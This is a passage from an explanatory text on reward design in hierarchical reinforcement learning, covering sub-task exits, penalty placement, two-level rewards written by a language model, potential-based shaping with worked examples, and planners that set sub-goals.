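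Only the difference between the two numbers affects the worker's choice. From the starting square, any penalty on A of more than 2 relative to B is enough, but a rough guess can fail elsewhere in the room. If the robot starts 3 steps from A and 7 from B, B is still better (11 steps in total against 13), but a relative penalty of 3 would make the worker choose A. If it starts 1 step from A and 9 from B, A is better (11 steps against 13), but a penalty of 20 would make the worker choose B. With the true difference of 6, the worker chooses correctly from all three squares.

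The designer therefore has to know the value of each exit, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier method that starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses and repeats. It finds the hierarchically optimal policy, but the repetition can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy. The exit values also change whenever the goal moves, and then the worker has to learn again.

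It is often simpler to define two sub-tasks, "leave by A" and "leave by B", and let the upper level choose between them. Each sub-task has only one successful ending, so the worker doesn't have to choose an exit. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another solution, which is to let the worker observe relevant facts about the wider task, such as the destination. The worker can then learn a different exit for each destination, but it has more situations to learn about. Recursive optimality is attractive partly because it avoids this extra learning. The taxi can learn to navigate once and use the same policy for pickups and deliveries.

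A carelessly defined ending for a sub-task can also trap the agent in a loop, which is worse than a detour. In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot starts in the left room of a two-room maze, and the goal is in the right room. Suppose the sub-task for the right room succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot returns to the left room. The sub-task there is to leave again, so the robot can go back and forth forever. The designer can fix this by counting only the goal as success, but Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make.

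The agent can also lose reward by finishing every sub-task it starts. In Dietterich's taxi experiment, the hierarchical policy responded slowly when passengers changed their destination, because the taxi kept driving to the old one. The policy reached the best possible performance after he let the agent choose again more and more often, until it did so at every step. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent using options never does worse by switching whenever another choice has a higher value.

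Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate this loss into two parts. In their example, each step gives a reward of −1. An upper level trained and run with every sub-task allowed to finish had an average return of −12. Letting the same policy choose again at every step raised the return to −11, and retraining it to run that way raised it to −8. But the retrained policy got only −14 when it had to let sub-tasks finish, so a designer should train the upper level for the way it will run. Liu and Jing still let sub-tasks finish while the agent collects experience, because this takes the agent to situations it would seldom reach by choosing again at every step. Their guarantee that choosing again helps covers all two-level hierarchies, but only some deeper ones.

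### Which level should receive a penalty

The nearest-exit problem concerns where the worker ends up, and a similar problem arises with constraints on how it gets there. Suppose the key is 4 steps away across a wet floor, or 7 steps away by a dry route. The worker loses 1 per step and gets a pseudo-reward for reaching the key, so it crosses the wet floor. To prevent this, the designer adds a penalty of 10 to the manager's reward whenever the robot walks on a wet floor.

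The manager soon learns that the command "fetch the key" leads to a penalty. But it can only decide whether to give the command, and it will keep giving it if the reward for a delivery is greater than the penalty and the steps together. The worker will keep crossing the wet floor because its own reward hasn't changed. The penalty will affect the route only if it is in the worker's reward and is more than 3, so that it outweighs the extra steps. The worker also has to observe which squares are wet.

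The design determines whether a penalty reaches the worker automatically. In MAXQ, and for options that learn as Sutton and colleagues describe, the worker's total reward includes the main task's reward while the worker runs, so a wet-floor penalty in the task reward would count toward that total. A worker trained on pseudo-reward alone would never receive the penalty.

Sending every penalty to the bottom level also causes problems. Dietterich gives his taxi a fuel tank, a filling station and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. The best route between two places doesn't depend on the fuel level, so the designer would like the navigation sub-task to ignore it. But the taxi runs out of fuel during a move, so the same move from the same square usually brings a penalty of 1 and occasionally the penalty of 20 as well. A sub-task that can't observe the fuel level can't predict when. Dietterich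 has the designer divide the reward by hand. The navigation sub-task gets the penalty for each move, and the root task, which observes the fuel level and can choose to refuel, gets the penalty for running out.

In both examples the penalty belongs with the level that can observe the danger and avoid it. Dietterich reports that dividing the reward was straightforward in all the problems he studied, though these were small and he had designed the hierarchies himself.

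### Rewards for what to do and how to do it

Some constraints apply only during particular sub-tasks. For example, a household robot might have to keep away from a stool while it is fetching or carrying an egg, but not while it is dealing with an apple. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, define two reward functions that can express such rules:

- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state s, the current sub-task o and the action a. It expresses how the agent should carry out a sub-task.
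- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous sub-task o⁻, the state s and the next sub-task o. It expresses which sub-task the agent should choose, including preferences about order.

The designer adds r_L and r_H to the rewards that make the agent competent. The worker receives its pseudo-reward plus r_L, and the upper level receives the task reward from each sub-task plus r_H.

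Qian and colleagues prove that these two functions can express rules that a flat reward, which depends only on the state and action, cannot. Suppose the robot has to alternate between apples and eggs as it moves them to the sink. Once one apple and one egg are there, the state doesn't record which came last. A flat reward therefore can't favour whichever item should come next, but the high-level reward can because it depends on o⁻. The proof for the low level is similar. When the robot passes the stool, the state and action may be the same whether it is going for an egg or an apple, but o is different.

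This is the propped-door problem from the previous section, where a reward machine supplied the missing memory. Here too, a flat reward would be enough if the state included the previous and current sub-tasks. Even the high-level reward has access to only one previous sub-task, so a rule about the last three would need more memory.

Qian and colleagues then tested whether a language model could write the two functions from a description in English. They gave GPT-4o the task, the rules and parts of the simulator's code, and asked it for eight candidate reward functions. They did this three times, which produced 24 candidates. They discarded code that didn't run, trained workers on the low-level rewards, and kept the workers that reached their sub-goals often enough. They then trained the upper level and kept the agents that completed the task. For comparison, they also trained agents with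 the same two levels on flat rewards that GPT-4o wrote from the same rules.

A robot has a different task in each of three simulations. In Rescue World, it delivers food and medical supplies in a disaster area. In iTHOR, a household simulator, it moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. In Kitchen, it makes a salad, and fixed programs carry out each sub-task, so only the upper level has to learn. The last two columns of the table give the share of policies at expert level, which is the highest possible score for following the rules.

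| Simulation | Rule about which sub-task comes next | Rule about how to carry it out | With two-level rewards | With flat rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | Avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies | 69% | 12.5% |
| iTHOR | Deliver a different item from the last one | Keep away from the stool when handling eggs | 62.5% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | None | 93% | 10% |

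These percentages cover only the candidates whose agents completed the task. With 24 candidates, the Rescue World figure of 69.23% must mean 9 out of 13, so only 9 of the original 24, or 38%, produced an agent that completed the task and followed both rules. In Kitchen, 13 of 24 did, or 54%. Leaving out the failed candidates probably doesn't explain the advantage over flat rewards, because flat candidates failed more often, both at running and at completing the task. But someone who asked for a single reward function and used it unchecked would do considerably worse than the table suggests.

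The researchers also trained agents without any reward for the rules. None reached expert level on the low-level rule in Rescue World or iTHOR, so competence at the sub-tasks was not enough to produce the desired behaviour. In iTHOR, agents trained with flat rewards averaged −35 on the stool rule, worse than the −23 averaged by agents with no reward for it. The flat rewards, written by GPT-4o, penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an object, not on its way there.

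The gap could come from the flat form itself or from the difficulty of writing flat rewards, and an experiment with expert-written rewards helps to separate the two explanations. In Rescue World and iTHOR, 80% and 100% of the policies trained with expert two-level rewards reached expert level, respectively, but none of those trained with expert flat rewards did, so the flat form itself was the obstacle. In Kitchen, all policies reached expert level with either form, because the state shows which vegetables the robot has already chopped. The gap of 93% against 10% in Kitchen must therefore come from the difficulty of writing the flat version. To reward chopping an onion, flat code has to work out what the robot is doing from coordinates and single moves, while two-level code can check whether the sub-task is "chop onion".

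Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people to watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well they followed the written rules. Half rated Rescue World and half rated Kitchen, without knowing which method had produced which agent. In Rescue World, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for agents with flat rewards. Most of the difference came from the rule about finishing one type of supply first (4.76 against 2.42), while ratings for avoiding hazards were similar. In Kitchen, the ratings for chopping order were 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with flat rewards. The participants could evidently see the difference, but they too judged only agents that had completed the task.

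All these results come from simulations with at most one rule per level. The researchers also supplied the list of sub-tasks in advance, and the rules depended on it. A reward for keeping away from the stool during "fetch an egg" is possible only if "fetch an egg" is one of the agent's sub-tasks. If the designer defined a single sub-task for fetching any object, r_L could not use o to tell eggs from apples.

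## Adding sub-goal rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In the two-level designs, each level has its own reward, but a single agent maximises one total reward. If the designer adds a reward for the key or the doorway to the reward for the parcel, a different policy may earn the highest total. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best.

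The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s) (the Greek letter phi), a number that measures progress. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds an extra reward to the task's own reward. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and the extra reward is the discount factor times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa, whatever potentials the designer picks. This property is called policy invariance. They also proved that no other form of extra reward can guarantee it unless the designer knows something about the environment's transition probabilities and rewards.

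### The robot in the doorway

Suppose the delivery robot is in a doorway with the parcel. One step takes it into the room and a second takes it to the desk, where the delivery earns 5 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the delivery is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the doorway.

To help the robot find the doorway during training, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each entry. The robot can now step back into the corridor, re-enter the doorway and repeat this forever. If it does, it gets the bonus on every second step, so its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. This is more than 4.5, so the best policy becomes to loop and never deliver the parcel.

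Now suppose the designer gives the doorway a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the doorway gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and leaving it in either direction gives a reward of −1. The robot starts in the doorway, so looping gives a discounted total of −1 + 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.66 − 0.66 + … = −1, while delivering the parcel gives −1 + 4.5 = 3.5.

| Extra reward | Return from delivering | Return from looping forever | Advantage of delivering |
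|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 for each entry | 4.5 | 4.74 | −0.24 |
| Potential of 1 at the doorway | 3.5 | −1 | 4.5 |

The loop occurred in a 1998 experiment cited in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

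Giving the bonus only once would also stop the loop, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which run the agent prefers. Suppose the door is already open, the key is one step away in the corridor, and the robot gets 1 for picking it up the first time. Going straight to the desk still returns 4.5. Fetching the key first delays the delivery to the fourth step but returns 1 + 0.9³ × 5, or about 4.65, so the robot fetches a key it doesn't need.

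If the potential is 1 in every state where the robot holds the key, picking up the key adds a reward of 0.9. Each of the next two steps adds −0.1, since 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The last step adds −1, because the run ends and the potential returns to 0. After discounting, these rewards sum to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0. The later penalties cancel the bonus for picking up the key, so the detour is worth only 3.645, the same as without the extra reward.

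### Why the extra rewards cancel

The same cancellation proves the theorem. Suppose a run goes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N. The extra rewards, with their discounts, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends remain:

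γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds if the run never ends and the potentials don't grow without limit, because γᴺ shrinks toward 0. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount, which is 1 in the doorway example.

The shift is the same for every policy, so it leaves their whole ranking unchanged, as Skalse and Abate's stricter standard requires.

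### The same effect from better starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found another way to understand the extra reward. Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Wiewiora compared two such learners, one that receives the extra reward F and one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s.

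After each step, a learner corrects the Q-value of the action it took by a fraction of its error. If r is the task's own reward and "max Q(s′)" is the highest Q-value in the next state, the error of the learner with extra rewards is

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)

The error of the other learner, whose Q-values are higher by the potential, is

r + γ[max Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

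These are the same terms in a different order. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value. It also does not affect the usual methods of exploring, which depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state.

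Potential-based shaping changes the reward, but it has the same effect as putting task knowledge into the starting value estimates, which Sutton and Barto recommend. When the Q-values are in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing them with the potentials. A neural network has no such table, so the extra reward is often more practical. The two methods also match exactly only if both learners see the same sequence of experiences, which *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) considers unrealistically strict.

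### What goes wrong without each condition

A designer might leave out γ and reward the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The robot then gets 1 for entering the doorway and −1 for leaving it, but the penalty comes one step later, so discounting makes it smaller than the reward. A robot that starts in the corridor and repeatedly enters and leaves the doorway gets 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, instead of the 0 it would get with γ included.

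That is less than the reward for the parcel, but it grows with the potential. With a potential of 10, looping earns 5.26, while going through the doorway to the desk earns 10 − 9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. The robot earns even more, the full 10, by entering the doorway and standing still. With γ in the formula, the robot gets 9 for entering and then loses 1 for every step it stands there. After discounting, these losses add up to exactly 9, which cancels the gain.

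The potential also has to be 0 where a run ends. Otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total, and the agent can change it by ending the run in a different state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering the worthless state and 109 for entering the good one. If both final potentials are 0, it gets 0 and 100.

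Many training programs also cut a run off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ would set the potential to 0 there too, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in runs that continue. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential at the time limit and calculate the largest error this can cause. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, keeping the usual potential changes the difference in return between two policies by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential, and a shorter limit would allow a larger error.

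Finally, the potential must not depend on the action. Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot to go into the room, and so gives "go in" a potential of 1 at the doorway and "step back" a potential of 0. Going in is worth 4.5. Stepping back, returning and then delivering is worth 3.645. The extra rewards lower each action's value by its potential, which gives 3.5 for going in and 3.645 for stepping back. A robot that picks the action with the higher value would now step back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain that an agent with action-dependent potentials has to add them back before it compares actions.

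The potential can change over time without changing the best policy, as long as the formula uses each state's potential at the moment the agent arrives there. It might change, for instance, when a planner revises its sub-goals.

### Potentials for sub-goals in a fixed order

The doorway potential is safe but not very helpful. It falls back to 0 as soon as the robot enters the room, so the robot loses credit for the sub-goal just when it makes further progress. A better potential would stay high after the robot reaches a sub-goal and rise again at the next one.

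Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind in a grid where an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. According to Klassen's slides, the potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The potential could depend on n because the state included a record of the flags collected.

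In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) let the potential depend on the history of the run instead. Their potential is a constant η times the number of sub-goals the agent has reached in the required order. Going back to an earlier sub-goal does not raise the count, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. The sum still telescopes, with the history up to each step in place of the state.

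In the delivery task with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is 1 once the robot has the key and 2 once it has also unlocked the door. Fetching the key adds 0.9 to the reward, and unlocking the door adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Each step between fetching the key and unlocking the door subtracts 0.1, and each step between unlocking the door and delivery subtracts 0.2. Delivery subtracts 2, but the robot also gets the reward for the parcel.

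Okudo and Yamada asked ten people to choose two sub-goals for each of two navigation tasks, a grid of four rooms and a pinball-like game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Another five people described in words how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it, and all five gave reaching the object and then grasping it as the two sub-goals. Okudo and Yamada compared four kinds of agent, including one with randomly chosen sub-goals and one whose potential was η at a sub-goal and 0 everywhere else, as in the doorway example. The table shows how much training each agent needed, so lower is better.

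| Task and measure | No extra reward | Count of people's sub-goals | Count of random sub-goals | Potential only at a sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: runs until the agent needed under 50 steps | 53.9 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 376 |
| Pinball: runs until the agent needed under 1,000 steps | 101 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 92 |
| Robot arm: rounds of training until 60% success | 110 | 75.1 | 175 | 189 |

The potential that applied only at a sub-goal made learning about seven times slower in the four rooms, even though it, like the others, is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This is probably because the agent loses as much reward when it leaves a sub-goal as it gained by reaching it, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal learns to avoid moving past the sub-goal.

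The evidence that counting sub-goals helps is less clear. The count beat no extra reward by a statistically significant margin in the pinball task, but not in the other two tasks. In the four rooms, random sub-goals did nearly as well as those people chose. Okudo and Yamada explain that about 65% of the random ones happened to be on a best route, compared with about 20% in pinball and none for the robot arm. The method was also sensitive to η. The best setting in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the goal reward, and a setting equal to the goal reward made learning worse in the four rooms.

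### Using arbitrary advice

Advice is often about actions, such as "moving right is good here", and can be hard to express as a potential. In 2015, researchers proposed a method meant to convert any such advice into a potential automatically, but Behboudian and colleagues showed that it has a flaw.

The method starts from the reward A that the adviser wants to give for an action, and looks for a potential Φ over states and actions for which γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A, where a′ is the agent's next action. The agent can learn Φ the way it learns values, by treating −A as a reward. Once it has done so, the extra reward it receives is exactly A. This is a reason to doubt that the best policy stays unchanged, because bad advice could then mislead the agent just as it would if the designer had added A directly.

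Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proposal's proof. The proof assumed that the extra rewards shift each action's value only by its starting potential, so setting all the potentials to 0 at the start would prevent any shift. The shift at each step is instead the current potential, which has changed by then and differs between actions. They tested this in a 2-by-2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. An agent using the original method did not find the best policy, even with more exploration, but an agent using a corrected method, which added the current potentials back to the action values, did.

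But when given good advice, which rewarded moving toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potentials for good actions kept falling during training, so when the agent chose an action, it added back less than had gone into its earlier rewards. This made the recommended actions look worse.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. In their method, PIES, the agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. It combines the two to choose actions, and the weight on the advice falls steadily to 0 during training. Good advice sped up learning in the small grid, a larger grid and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agent also recovered from bad advice in the small grid. However, they set the weight to reach 0 after 5 runs for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. A designer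 who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to find a suitable rate by trial and error.

Fading the advice out also causes problems if the agent needs it throughout. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. All their agents received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. With PIES, the score rose at first but fell quickly as the weight on the bonus approached 0, halfway through training, and never recovered.

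Another method let the agent keep its bonuses until the end of the run, then subtracted them all at once so that they cancelled out. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Discounting greatly shrinks a reward at the end of a long run, so the final penalty has to be enormous to cancel the earlier bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, it would have to be about 23,000 times their discounted total.

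Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus for an action only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. It doesn't require the extra rewards to cancel. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the agent's current policy on the task reward, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

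Suppose the robot is in the doorway and its policy is to go in, which is worth 4.5, while stepping back is worth 3.645. Suppose also that it expects no bonuses later in the run. The difference is 0.855, so ADOPS would leave a bonus of 0.5 for stepping back unchanged but reduce a bonus of 2 to slightly less than 0.855. A potential that depends only on the state could never favour stepping back by even 0.5. ADOPS is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues that no other form is safe in every environment, because it uses value estimates, which contain information about the particular environment.

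The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Value estimates are usually poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried a version that phases in the correction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the only environment they tested, this version scored significantly higher than the curiosity bonus alone, and every version of ADOPS beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policy.

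### What the guarantee leaves open

Sub-goal rewards that leave the best policy unchanged also leave mistakes in the original reward function uncorrected. If the robot gets a reward of 5 whenever a scanner in the room reads the parcel's barcode, and bringing only a copy of the label would earn the same reward, no potential will make the copy a worse choice. The designer has to choose an original reward that expresses the objective.

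The guarantee also does not cover learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can direct exploration away from useful parts of the environment.

The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. If the designer uses the values from the first delivery example as potentials, every correct step earns exactly 0 in total, including the delivery, and waiting at the start earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729, or about −0.07, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately. Rewarding the discounted changes in value, rather than the values themselves, avoids counting the same parcel several times.

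Even this potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested it on agents in an empty 25 by 25 grid. Agents whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the starting values are too high, the value of each action the agent tries drops below those of the untried actions, so it keeps trying the others. If they are too low, a poor action tried early can end up with a higher value than the untried ones.

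Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes every reward before the last step by the same amount and can bring those rewards into line with the starting values. The best policy stays the same, but the reward for the last step changes by a larger amount, which can bias the agent toward or against ending a run.

A potential that rises smoothly can penalise small steps in the right direction. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.9 to 0.95 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.9 = −0.045.

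The choice of potential mattered much in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid while seeing only a small area around them. A wall with a single gap blocked the way in one task. In the other, the barrier was a strip of lava with a gap, and touching the lava ended the attempt without reward. In the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable route than with no extra reward. A potential based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit, presumably because it leads agents toward the lava instead of the gap. No agent learned the task in 20 trainings with a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away.

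The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The potential was −1 at the start and rose toward 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because the run ends there. Halfway along, stepping into the lava therefore earned an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned only about 0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has only begun to learn can't accurately estimate the total reward for a whole run, and with a real robot, the deaths matter even if the final policy is perfect.

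In the wall task, some agents with the shortest-route potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small positive reward that agents far from the goal received for standing still. But the loops continued when they shifted the potential to remove this reward, and the cause is still unknown.

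These agents show that training with a potential can end in a different policy from training without it. The theorem compares exact returns, but real training stops after a limited time and relies on estimates. Many programs also rescale the rewards during training, so the cancellation is only approximate. *TACO* (2026) uses the same formula in a training method for language models that use tools, but presents the theorem as support for the design rather than as a guarantee.

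Potentials could save a designer a lot of tuning even when they don't speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary extra rewards for a humanoid robot. Learning with potentials was only marginally faster, but the results depended much less on how large the designer made the extra rewards.

### Potentials from vision-language models

If a mistake in the potential can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, a designer can get the potential from a cheap, unreliable source. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used small vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They gave the model a short description of a task, such as opening a microwave, and pairs of images from the agent's attempts. The model chose the image in each pair that was closer to the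 goal. A neural network learned from these choices to score each image, and the researchers converted the scores into potentials between 0 and 0.9. They kept the potential below the goal's reward of 1 so that reaching the goal would always earn a positive net reward.

In tests of the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms, the model's choices between two images agreed with the true distances to the goal between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second.

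Even so, agents with these potentials learned faster than agents given only the goal reward in all five tasks where the choices were better than chance. In the other two, they did slightly better. Müller and Kudenko also trained agents that received the scores directly as extra reward. This helped about as much as the potential in two of the five tasks, but in the other three it interfered with learning, and some agents settled on poor policies.

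Müller and Kudenko also tested a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate in place of the model. Agents learned faster as the accuracy rose, with clear gains from 60% upward. When every answer was wrong, the potential was highest far from the goal, and the agents at first did worse than those without any extra reward. But they still learned to open the door, and by the end they had overtaken the agents without extra reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected rewards may have made the agents explore more.

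The potential in these experiments also changed during training, as the network learned from new comparisons. The researchers recalculated the rewards of stored experiences after each update so that the agent did not learn from outdated rewards. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of rewards that change during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as an unresolved problem.

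## Planners that choose sub-goals and steer actions toward them

In the previous section, the sub-goals stayed the same throughout training. A planner chooses sub-goals while the agent is working, so the delivery robot can look for the porter if the key is missing. Any reward for reaching sub-goals then has to follow a plan that may change during a run, sometimes because of something the robot did.

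### One round of the loop

For the delivery robot, the loop might go like this:

1. The planner reads the state. The robot is in the corridor without the key, and the door is locked.
2. The planner picks a sub-goal, "have the key".
3. The worker moves toward the key. During training, it gets a pseudo-reward for approaching or reaching it.
4. A checking program tests whether the robot has the key.
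5. If it does, the planner moves on to "door open". If the worker runs out of time, the planner keeps the sub-goal or replaces it, perhaps with "find the porter".

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses this loop in TextCraft, a text-only game modelled on Minecraft, where the agent has to make several intermediate items to craft a final one. A language model first reads 50 example runs by people and writes two short programs, one to split a run into sub-goals and one to check whether the agent has reached a sub-goal. A small planner and a small worker then learn from the split examples and practise in a simulation. The worker returns control to the planner when it reaches its sub-goal or hits a step limit. Without the limit, a worker with a sub-goal it couldn't reach would never return control, and the planner couldn't change the plan.

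The agent crafted the item in 56% of games, compared with 52% for an agent that used GPT-3.5 to break down the task during play. It took 3 seconds per game instead of 164, because it no longer needed the language model.

The checking step is easier if each sub-goal is a condition of the world. Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues recommend this in *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems* over the more common practice of splitting a task into named sub-tasks. A robot can finish a sub-task called "open the door" and leave the door shut, but a sensor can test the condition "the door is open". The condition also lets the robot explain that it opened the door so that it could deliver the item. If a draught closes the door, the planner can detect this and repair the plan.

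### Steering by reward or by search

In SCOPE, the planner influences the worker's actions through training. The worker practises many sub-goals and learns a policy that takes the sub-goal as an input. After training, the planner only has to supply the sub-goal, and nobody has to calculate a reward. But if the worker has learned to cross wet floors, a new penalty for wet floors has no effect until the designer retrains the worker.

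An agent can also choose its actions by searching while it runs. It needs a world model, a program that predicts the results of its actions. The agent considers several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, adds up the predicted penalties and carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. Then it observes the new state and searches again.

In the earlier example, a key is 4 steps away across a wet floor or 7 steps away by a dry route. With a penalty of 1 per step and 10 for walking on a wet floor, the routes total 14 and 7, so the robot takes the dry one. If the floor dries, the totals become 4 and 7, and the robot changes its route at the next search without any training. However, searching takes computation at every step, and a mistake in the world model can immediately cause a bad action. For example, if the model leaves out a glass wall, the robot will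 try to walk through it.

### Turning a plan into a potential

The two approaches can also be combined, with a planner that searches over sub-goals and a reward that passes the result to a learning agent. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It was designed to avoid world models that predict one step at a time, because such models accumulate errors and can end up predicting impossible states.

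Their agent learns two numbers for each state s and each nearby sub-goal g:

- r(s, g) is the discounted task reward that the agent collects on the way to g.
- Γ(s, g) is the discount for the journey. If γ = 0.9 and the journey always takes five steps, Γ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It is lower if the agent sometimes fails to arrive.

The planner uses these numbers to calculate the value of each sub-goal from the values of its neighbours:

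v(g) = the largest value of r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) × v(g′) over all nearby sub-goals g′

There are few sub-goals, so the planner can quickly repeat this calculation until the values converge. It then uses the same formula, with s in place of g, to get a value for each ordinary state near a sub-goal. This value is the potential described in the previous section, so the agent's extra reward for a step from s to s′ is γv(s′) − v(s).

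Suppose the delivery robot is 2 steps from the key and 4 steps from the porter, in opposite directions. After reaching either one, it needs 5 more steps to get the door open. Delivery then takes 3 steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last, so "door open" has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Later, somebody closes a corridor, and the trip from the key to the door now takes 10 steps.

| Route | Value at first | Value after the corridor closes |
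|---|---|---|
| Key, then door | 0.9² × 0.9⁵ × 0.81 = 0.387 | 0.9² × 0.9¹⁰ × 0.81 = 0.229 |
| Porter, then door | 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁵ × 0.81 = 0.314 | 0.314 |

At first, a step toward the key earns an extra reward of 0 and a step toward the porter earns about −0.07. Once the planner has the new travel time, a step toward the porter earns 0 and a step toward the key earns about −0.06. The extra reward then steers the robot along the new route, even if the designer changes nothing and the robot has never made a full delivery that way.

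Lo and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms and in PinBall, the ball-and-obstacles game from the previous section, with and without realistic ball velocities. The agents learned much faster with the planner in all three tasks. When agents learned directly from the sub-goal values instead of using them as a potential, they learned more slowly or ended with worse policies. One reason is that the sub-goal values cover only routes that pass through sub-goals, whereas an agent with a potential can still learn to take a shortcut.

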